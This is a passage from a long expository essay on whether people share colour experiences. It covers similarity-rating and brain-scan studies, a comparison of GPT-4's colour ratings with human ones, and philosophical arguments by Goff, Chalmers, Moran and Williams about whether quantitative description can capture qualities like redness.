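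*Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (Bosten and Franklin, 2025) showed that the apparent changes with age in children's similarity ratings could be due to carelessness. Children were simulated by replacing some of the adults' ratings with random answers, from 20 per cent for a three-year-old down to 5 per cent for a twelve-year-old, and adding some scatter. The simulated children showed the same changes as the real ones. If adults rate a pair 1 on a scale from 1 to 4, errors can only raise the average. With a fifth of the answers random, it becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. This undermines the claim that similarity changes with age, but not the finding that children's colour structures resemble adults'.

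Bosten and Franklin also doubt that similarity ratings reveal anything about qualia in particular. Models of basic colour signals early in the visual system predict such ratings well, and a change anywhere from the cones to the cortex could alter them. Bosten and Franklin are right that the ratings cannot show where a difference arises. Someone who studies qualia structures could answer that if a change in the cones makes two colours look more alike, it also changes the experience. It is harder to show that the ratings depend on how colours look and not on what people know about them, and Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge may contribute.

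### Predicting colours from other people's brains

Brain scans avoid the problem of ratings. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, scanned 15 people with normal colour vision while they watched expanding red, green or yellow rings at two levels of brightness. In separate scans, the participants watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across their field of view. These scans showed which parts of each person's visual cortex respond to which parts of the scene.

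The researchers used only the black-and-white scans to align the 15 brains with one another. According to Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?*, they then trained a computer model on the colour scans of everyone except one person, and it predicted which colours that person was seeing significantly better than chance. The method works because each visual area responds most strongly to different colours in different parts of the visual field, and people share this pattern. In one area, for example, the parts that cover the centre of the visual field respond most strongly to yellow, while those that cover the edges respond most strongly to red.

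This is some evidence against the inversion that Nida-Rümelin discussed, in which tomatoes cause the signals in one person that leaves cause in others. The computer might well have misclassified such a person's scans. But with only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a rare condition. It also didn't test blue, and the scanner measures activity over millimetres of tissue, so two brains could produce similar scans and still differ in the details of how their cells respond.

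The computer needs only a brain pattern that reliably goes with red light, and that pattern may have little to do with whatever makes the light look red. Bannert told Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, that people's colour experiences might differ drastically even if their brains respond similarly. Physicalists can reply that identical brain activity would produce identical colour experiences, but the scans show only that the activity is similar, and nobody knows which similarities matter.

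### GPT-4's colour ratings

Four of the researchers behind the 93-colour experiment also compared people with two language models in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024). They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, to judge the similarity of the same 93 colours. They gave each colour as a hex code, six characters that set how much red, green and blue light a screen produces. For example, "FF0000" is pure red.

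The human table was the average of the ratings from all 426 colour-typical participants. As a check, the researchers also matched it with distances calculated directly from the RGB screen values, with CIELAB distances, and with the colour-blind participants' ratings. The correlations here are between the rank orders of the distances.

| Compared with colour-typical people | Correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 |
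|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7 |

GPT-4's matching rate was 91 per cent, while the rate between groups of people was only 51 per cent. Those groups had 128 members each, so their tables were noisier than an average of 426 people, and the difference in rates doesn't show that GPT-4 resembled people more than they resemble one another. CIELAB did worse than GPT-3.5 despite its higher correlation, possibly because the method compares the sizes of the distances as well as their order. If people's ratings level off for very different colours and CIELAB's distances don't, the tables will disagree even where the order is the same.

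GPT-4 can't simply have applied one of these distance formulas to the codes, because neither formula matched the human table. It more likely learned the structure from what people have written about colours, much as Marmor's early-blind students learned the colour circle from conversation. GPT-4 was larger than GPT-3.5 and had some training on images, so it isn't clear which difference explains its success. When the researchers showed a version of GPT-4 the coloured patches instead of the codes, it matched people slightly less well.

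If the structure did come mainly from text, language conveys the relations among colours more precisely than four hue names would suggest. Numbers and words together could then give someone who had never seen colour a very accurate map of colours. Mary could have got such a map from her library, without testing anyone.

Given this result, anyone who thinks that matching ratings are enough to show matching experiences would have to accept that GPT-4 sees colours much as we do, which Kawakita and colleagues do not claim. A strong structuralist can avoid this conclusion in two ways. One is to adopt Lyre's view that a structure amounts to an experience only in a system that is conscious for some further reason. The other is to say that the relevant structure holds among the system's internal states, not among the ratings it produces. GPT-4 might then give human-like ratings without internal states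 related to one another as our colour experiences are. But if so, human ratings are also only indirect evidence of the structure of human experience.

GPT-4's success also strengthens the worry that people rate colours by what they know about them. The colour-blind participants were native English speakers like the others and had presumably heard the same things about red and green, yet their ratings were different. So the ratings must depend on vision, but perhaps only because people use it to identify the patches. Someone who mistakes a green patch for a red one and then rates it by what they know about red would also give unusual ratings. With 93 colours shown for a quarter of a second, I doubt that people relied mainly on names, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

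### Does the same structure mean the same colours?

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen argues that similar structures don't show that people see the same colours. *New Scientist* had described the research as "the strongest evidence yet" that they do. Allen points out that language models can match people's ratings, but this doesn't show that the models have colour experiences. He also objects that, on the structural view, if you and I see red differently, we must see every other colour differently too, a consequence Lyre accepts.

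Kawakita and colleagues would accept the first objection. They describe a match as "one of the necessary conditions" for two people to have the same experiences, and say that other conditions may also have to hold. A successful match therefore removes one reason for thinking your red differs from mine, but it doesn't rule out that all your colour experiences differ from mine while having the same relations among them.

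The argument from a single difference is more troubling for structuralists, because nobody's ratings match anyone else's perfectly. Even the colour-typical groups matched on only half of the colours, though noise may explain much of that. If how a colour looks depends on all its relations to other colours, and no two people have the same structure, then perhaps no two people share a single colour experience. A structuralist could reply that sameness comes in degrees. Moving one of the 93 colours on the map changes 92 of the 4,278 distances between colours. Each of the other colours keeps 91 of its 92 distances, so on this view it should look only slightly different. This reply is reasonable, but it makes "Do we see the same red?" a question about how similar two structures are, and a matching rate is a poor measure of that.

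Kawakita and colleagues also conjecture that if two structures do not match exactly, the experiences must differ. This is plausible if the tables capture how the colours look. But their tables also contain errors, and perhaps reflect what people know, so an imperfect match doesn't prove that the experiences differ.

They also suggest collecting judgements that compare experiences from different senses. A musical note may remind someone of a colour, but it resembles other notes more. Chalmers raised the possibility that a space of sounds could have the same shape as a space of colours, and these judgements would help to tell the two apart.

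### A structure inside redness

Similarity ratings compare one experience with others, but Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, want to explain what a single experience of red is like in itself. They work on *integrated information theory*, which holds that every experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a physical system, such as part of a brain. Two people's reds would then be the same if the corresponding causal structures were the same, whatever similarity ratings they gave. The theory starts from what we notice when we attend to an experience, such as that the visual field has parts and that some of them contain others. But redness seems to have no parts, so the theorists have nothing to start from.

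Hendren and colleagues therefore propose to start from similarity ratings such as Kawakita and colleagues'. Scientists would then find the groups of nerve cells that support each colour experience and calculate a causal structure for each colour from how those cells affect one another. If the theory is right, the structure for red should be more like orange's than blue's, in line with people's ratings. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment might measure how similar the structures are.

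Nobody has done this yet. Scientists don't know which cells are involved, and the calculations are extremely demanding. Hendren and colleagues call the supposed structure of a colour a "kernel" and admit that the word is only a placeholder. They also accept that similarity ratings can't prove that two experiences are the same.

If scientists could do the calculations, the ratings would provide a real test, since the causal structures might not fit them. But Hendren and colleagues expect several ways to align any two of these structures, for example by brightness instead of hue. They propose to look for the feature whose alignment reproduces the ratings. With enough features to choose from, one may fit by chance. The test would be much stronger if scientists chose the feature using some of the colours and then checked whether it predicted the ratings of the others.

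## Whether numbers can state a quality at all

Researchers can match tables of similarity to find out which of your colours corresponds to which of mine, but they can't find out how either colour looks this way. The philosopher Philip Goff thinks nobody could learn how a colour looks from physical science, because of a decision Galileo made in the seventeenth century.

Goff writes in Scientific American's *Galileo's Big Mistake* that before Galileo, people thought colours lay on the surfaces of things and smells floated through the air. On Goff's account, Galileo moved such qualities into the perceiver because he wanted to describe the physical world completely in mathematics, and no equation captures the spicy taste of paprika. A tomato still had its size, shape, location and motion, but its redness was now in the consciousness of whoever looked at it. Galileo wrote in *The Assayer* (1623)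 that colours and tastes "reside only in consciousness" and would vanish if there were no living creatures, a passage that the Oxford philosopher Alex Moran quotes in *Grounding the Qualitative*.

Goff argues that physical science has succeeded because Galileo designed it to leave consciousness out, so its success gives us no reason to expect it to explain consciousness. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but Galileo's plan doesn't limit what later scientists can do. Physicists have since added properties he didn't include, such as electric charge and spin. Goff needs a further argument that no such addition would help explain redness.

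### Goff's argument

Goff gives that argument in *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to his critics, where he answers the physicist Carlo Rovelli. It has four steps:

1. Physical science describes the world in a purely quantitative vocabulary, as a structure of causes and effects.
2. Such a vocabulary cannot express the redness of a red experience.
3. To explain redness reductively, a theory would have to express it and then account for it in more basic physical terms.
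4. So physical science cannot explain redness reductively.

Goff grants that numbers can give the location of red in a space of hue, lightness and saturation, but denies that the location fully conveys the redness. He also considers a colour-blind neuroscientist, who can't learn from textbooks what it is like to see red. He thinks that people get information by attending to their experiences, and that the language of physical science cannot convey this information. This claim goes beyond the obvious point that reading about red doesn't produce an experience of it.

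Goff separates the problem of whether numbers can state a quality from the problem of why anyone has experiences at all. A machine can respond to red objects, and we may call it "sensitive" to red or even "aware" of it, but it doesn't follow that the machine experiences anything. Goff thinks that even if physicists explained why we have experiences, they would still have to account for the qualities.

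### Is physics purely quantitative?

A number becomes a physical description only when someone says what it measures. The law for the electric force between two charges has the same form as the law of gravity:

F = kq₁q₂ / r²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them and k is a constant. To tell which law is about gravity, a reader has to know what the letters stand for, and "mass" and "charge" are not numbers. Goff could reply that physicists distinguish charge from mass by what each does. Charges can attract or repel, for example, while masses only attract. His argument would then depend less on physics using numbers than on physics describing only causes and effects.

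Physicists also have to connect their theories with what people observe. Carnap (1966), in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, notes that philosophers reserve the word "observable" for properties such as blue, hard and hot, whereas physicists also apply it to quantities they can measure fairly directly. He saw no sharp boundary between the two. He also discusses Frank Ramsey's device, now called a *Ramsey sentence*, which replaces every theoretical term with a variable, so that "Electrons do such and such" becomes "There is something that does such and such". The words for what people observe remain, so if "blue" is among them, the language of physics is not purely quantitative.

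Goff can answer that "blue" is then part of the evidence for the theory, not part of its account of the world. This is convincing for electrons, because a physicist can use an instrument reading instead of the colour of a test strip. It is less convincing for colour vision, where scientists want to explain how colours look. To measure redness, Hurvich and Jameson needed observers who could tell whether a light looked reddish. A science of colour vision can keep words like "reddish", as theirs did. Goff's first step is therefore plausible for physics in a narrow sense, but not for all of colour science.

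### Does the word "red" do any better?

Goff's second step seems to leave qualitative words with an advantage. Some people make a similar complaint, that quantitative language is a degeneration in which we lose something essential. Carnap answered it in "The Magic View of Language", a chapter of his 1966 book that Tuboly (2024) summarises in *An Introduction to Philosophy of Science*. Carnap blamed the complaint on the belief that words have a natural relation to their meanings, as if a word carried part of the thing it names.

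Carnap wanted quantitative and qualitative language to complement each other. He thought that people impose numbers on nature, and that doing so gives them a smaller vocabulary and more exact laws. He associated the qualitative, intuitive approach with Goethe and considered it useful for discovering new facts, especially in young fields. The patients who said that red "glowed" after gene therapy are a good example, because McKyton's team designed its measurements around what they said.

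His diagnosis fits "red" well. Neither the sound of the word nor its spelling resembles the colour. English speakers know which look the word stands for because they have seen red things and heard people call them red. They could learn what a number stands for in the same way. In Munsell's notation, a strong red is 5R 4/14, where 5R gives the hue, 4 the lightness and 14 the vividness. A painter who has used the atlas for years may be able to picture the colour on reading the code. Knut Nordby, the vision scientist without working cones, could not have pictured it from either the code or the word.

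Goff might say that the painter has turned the code into a colour name, so it is now a qualitative word that happens to contain digits. That seems right, but it changes the argument. The question is now whether someone could fully understand a description without having seen colours, not whether the description uses numbers. In her room, Mary could fully understand the physical terms, and on Goff's view no combination of them would convey how red looks.

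In this form, the second step depends on the same intuition as Jackson's argument and faces the same replies, including Churchland's parody about ectoplasm.

### Explaining what a theory cannot express

Goff's third step, that a theory can explain only what it can express, gets some support from Carnap's own account of explanation. According to Tuboly, Carnap held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from a law together with another fact:

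- Everyone whose brain is in state N sees red.
- Anna's brain is in state N.
- Therefore, Anna sees red.

The deduction would fail if the law did not contain the words "sees red". In general, nobody can deduce an informative conclusion about redness from premises that neither mention it nor come with a definition of it.

But on this account, scientists can make a theory express redness just by adding one law that contains the word. Goff would regard such a law as a mere correlation. He makes this complaint about integrated information theory in Scientific American, arguing that even if a certain mathematical quantity always goes with consciousness, we still want to know why. To explain the law, scientists would need to define redness in physical terms, as chemists define water by what it does.

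A theory can also help explain a fact that it can't state. An astronomer's almanac gives the positions of the sun and moon for 12 August 2026, but it can't express the thought that the sun is going dark *now*. Someone watching the eclipse in northern Spain that evening could still use the almanac to explain why the sun was going dark now, by adding that it was 12 August 2026. Many physicalists think the phenomenal concept "this look" works similarly.

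The comparison shows that a theory may be able to explain what it cannot express, but it doesn't show that redness has been explained. A watcher who knows the date has nothing left to ask about why the sun is going dark now, whereas Mary can know that "this look" is brain state N and still ask why N looks like this. Goff's conclusion may therefore be true, but the reason would be the explanatory gap that Levine described, not the vocabulary of physics.

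### From structure, only structure

David Chalmers and Torin Alter have defended a related argument about deduction rather than expression. *Dynamics* here means how a structure changes over time.

1. Physical descriptions give only structure and dynamics.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Some truths about experience, such as how red looks, are not truths about structure and dynamics.
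4. So nobody could deduce them from a physical description.

This version avoids some of Goff's difficulties. It makes no difference that "charge" isn't a number, as long as physicists define charge by what charged things do. It also applies to a theory with any number of new quantities, if physicists define them the same way.

Daniel Stoljar objects to the second premise. Relations among the parts of a thing can determine what the whole thing is like in itself. If three points are 3, 4 and 5 metres apart, for example, the triangle they form has a right angle. This is a fact about the triangle, not about its relation to anything else. So if "structural" means "relational", structural facts can entail a non-structural one.

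Defenders of the argument can answer by defining "structural" more carefully. Chalmers counts a description as structural if one can write it as a Ramsey sentence whose remaining words are all logical, mathematical, spatial or temporal, or concern laws and causes. "Has a right angle" then counts as structural, so the triangle is no longer a counterexample.

Given this definition, the second premise is hard to deny, but the argument depends more on the third. Structuralists such as Lyre think that the look of red consists in its relations to other looks. If they can also explain those relations by what happens in the brain, using only the permitted words, then how red looks is a truth about structure. The argument gives them no independent reason to think they can't, but it does make clear how much they have to show, because "looks more alike than" is not among the permitted words.

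Stoljar's doubts about what we can say about Mary are relevant to the first premise. If some physical truths we don't yet know concern more than structure, the premise is true of current physics but not of everything physical.

### What the structure is made of

Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in the 1920s where such truths might lie. Physics describes an electron by properties such as mass and charge, and describes those properties by what they make the electron do. It doesn't describe what the electron is in itself. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff compares a physicist to a chess player who can know every rule and win every game without knowing what the pieces are made of.

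*Russellian monism* is the view that whatever has the structure described by physics also has a nature of its own, and that this nature makes up or underlies experience. Philosophers call these hidden natures *quiddities*. Chalmers distinguishes *narrowly physical* properties, which physics describes, from *broadly physical* ones, which include the quiddities. On this view, Mary's textbooks covered everything narrowly physical but left out the quiddities, so her ignorance of red doesn't count against the view that experience is broadly physical.

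Goff believes that the quiddities are simple forms of consciousness, a view called *panpsychism*. He argues that we know the nature of one small part of the material world directly, because our own experience is the nature of some of the matter in our brains. Physics gives us a black-and-white outline of everything else, and he thinks the simplest way to fill it in is "with the same pen". The argument depends heavily on the premise about brains, which physicalists will reject unless they already accept some form of Russellian monism.

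The physicist Sean Carroll objects that physics already explains how particles move, so consciousness would have no effect on them. Goff replies that an electron's charge and its simple consciousness are the same thing. In his view, when an electron moves in an electric field, its consciousness makes it move, although physicists describe only the movement. Carroll also points out that an electron's charge never changes, whereas experience changes constantly. Goff answers that human experience changes because brains do, and that a very simple mind could have a single unchanging experience. His replies make the view consistent, but they mean that no experiment on an electron could test it.

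Even if electrons have experiences, a panpsychist has to explain how billions of these experiences combine into one person's experience of red. Goff calls this problem more tractable than Levine's because it requires explaining complex qualities by simple ones, not qualities by quantities. He may be right, but nobody has shown which simple qualities would make up the look of red, or why they would not make up the look of green.

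Russellian monism also implies that numbers cannot replace qualities. On this view, no set of measurements conveys the look of red because measurements record only what things do, while the look belongs to their intrinsic nature.

### The redness of the tomato

Moran argues that panpsychists have solved too little, even if they are right about experience. He sets out the problem as Goff sees it:

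1. Physical properties are quantitative.
2. Mental properties are qualitative.
3. Qualitative properties are not identical to quantitative ones.
4. Qualitative properties are not *grounded* in quantitative ones either. (One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first, as a thing is red in virtue of being scarlet.)
5. So mental properties are neither identical to physical properties nor grounded in them.

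A panpsychist escapes the conclusion by denying the first premise, holding that broadly physical properties include conscious ones. Moran then replaces "mental properties" with the colours, sounds, smells and tastes of objects. When people look at a tomato, they seem to see a simple quality spread over its skin, not a quality of their own minds. If this quality is on the tomato, we have to ask how particles can give rise to it. Saying that the particles are conscious doesn't help, because the redness of the skin isn't an experience. Moran thinks we should look for one solution to both problems.

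Goff can avoid the challenge by agreeing with Galileo that the tomato has no such quality and that people project it from their experience. Moran sees some evidence that Goff does agree. But Goff has also written that Russell and Eddington found a way to return to the physical world the qualities that Galileo had taken out of it. If Moran is right, they returned only the qualities of experiences.

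Other forms of Russellian monism may do better. The philosopher Sam Coleman defends *panqualityism*, the view that the quiddities are qualities that can exist without anyone experiencing them. These might make up both the redness of the tomato and how red looks to a viewer. Brian Cutter, whose own version also starts from qualities that are not conscious, thinks panqualityism is well suited to explaining the colours of objects but not to explaining experience. Moran is less sure that it fails to explain experience. Any such view would still have to explain how some of the qualities come to be experienced.

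### Giving the colours back to objects

Michelle Liu and Edward Feser go further than Goff in rejecting Galileo's decision, holding that tomatoes really are red in the way they look red. Feser takes this view from the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas. It also appeals to some physicalists, including David Armstrong, who thought that materialists should "put these qualities back into the physical world again" (quoted by Moran).

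Byrne and Hilbert also place colour on the tomato, but they identify it with a type of reflectance, which physicists can state in numbers. Liu and Feser mean the simple quality people seem to see. Chalmers calls this quality "perfect redness", the kind of colour things might have had in the Garden of Eden, although he doesn't think tomatoes have it.

The view has the advantage of taking the way the world looks at face value and removing the reason to think redness is in the head. But people disagree about which light is a pure green, and a patch that looks orange on its own looks brown in bright surroundings. If each surface has one perfect colour, some observers with normal vision must be wrong about it, and no measurement could determine which. A defender could say that a surface has many colours at once, each visible to different people, but the world would then contain far more qualities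 than anyone had supposed. A simpler theory might leave these qualities out, since physicists can predict what light and surfaces will do without mentioning them.

Treating redness as a property of the tomato doesn't make it easier to derive from numbers either. Levine's question about brains can also be asked about apples. Moran quotes Sydney Shoemaker, who imagined looking at a shiny apple and asking how *this* could be a reflectance property of a cloud of particles.

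Moran accepts that qualities differ radically from quantities but holds that quantities ground them. In his view, only the fundamental physical properties are purely quantitative, and the redness of a rose exists in virtue of them. He compares this with the smile of a cat, which isn't identical to the cat but is nothing over and above the smiling cat. He adds that grounding may leave explanatory gaps, particularly where it connects very different kinds of property.

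An obvious objection is that the same particles could have been arranged in the same way without any redness. Philosophers usually assume that a ground guarantees what it grounds, so this would mean that the particles don't ground the redness. Moran rejects that assumption. Suppose all swans are white. This general fact seems to hold because of facts about each particular swan. But all those facts could have held while there was an extra, black swan, and then the general fact would have been false.

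The swan example doesn't settle the matter, because one can reply that the full ground includes the fact that there are no other swans, and that this fuller ground does guarantee the result. It is hard to see what fact could be added in the same way for the rose. If the complete physical facts don't guarantee its redness, Moran's view is also hard to tell apart from the dualist view that extra laws connect matter with qualities. Goff, too, doubts that it is a form of physicalism. Moran gives a reason to think that qualities might depend on quantities despite the gap, but he doesn't show how to work out a quality from the quantities that ground it.

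### Five ways to connect structure and quality

Williams (2025), in *Structure & Quality*, tries to describe mathematically how structure and quality might be related. He defines structure as whatever one can describe completely in abstract terms, and qualities as the "ineffable, intrinsic properties" that we know from experience. He distinguishes five relations between them and illustrates these with *cellular automata*, grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. The colours in his examples stand for qualities. In the best-known cellular automaton, Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

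| Relation | What determines the next step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Structure; the model has no qualities | The ordinary Game of Life in black and white |
| Structural | Structure, which also determines the qualities | The same game, with cells in crowded areas coloured redder |
| Qualitative | Qualities | The set "red, green" becomes "red, green, blue" |
| Mixed | Both together | A red cell needs exactly two neighbours, a blue one at least two blue neighbours |
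| Equivalent | Either one, with the same result | The Game of Life, with colours that record each cell's surroundings |

In the last example, a cell's colour shows whether it and each of its eight neighbours are alive, which takes 2⁹ = 512 colours. One can calculate the colours from the pattern of live cells, or the pattern from the colours, and rules stated for either give the same game. Williams finds this relation the most attractive and connects it with Russellian monism. He admits that its appeal is partly its beauty and that he has no solid case for it.

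He also measures how much structure and quality reveal about each other. Let H(S) be the *entropy* of the structural states, a measure of how uncertain we are about which one is present, and let H(S|Q) be the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the quality. The share of the uncertainty that the quality removes is

q = 1 − H(S|Q) / H(S)

and a second number, s, measures in the same way how much the structure reveals about the quality. (The formula as Williams prints it lacks the "1 −", but his worked example requires it.)

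Suppose the three structural states in that example are equally likely brain states and the two qualities are looks, with the first two states going with red and the third with green. Our initial uncertainty about the brain state is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The look is red two times out of three, which leaves two possible states, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Green leaves no uncertainty. The average is 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.667 bits, so q = 1 − 0.667/1.585 ≈ 0.579. Anyone who knows the brain state also knows the look, so s = 1.

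A value of s = 1 does not prove that a quantitative description can replace a qualitative one, because someone must first supply a list that pairs brain states with looks. If the first two states were paired with green and the third with red, neither number would change. The numbers therefore can't distinguish a person from someone whose red and green are exchanged.

This would not surprise Williams, who doesn't believe that anyone can derive qualities from structure by reasoning from first principles, and who treats the five relations as hypotheses about how the world might be. The way he defines qualities also settles in advance the question Goff argues about. If qualities are ineffable, neither numbers nor words can state them. And if they are intrinsic, strong structuralism, which accepts that looks exist, has no place among the five relations. The nearest is the functional relation,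 but Williams describes that as the view that qualities don't exist or don't matter.

In the calculation, Williams writes the two qualities as 0 and 1. The colours in his automata are labels too. One could print the grids in grey, with different hatching for each colour, and every cell would behave as before.
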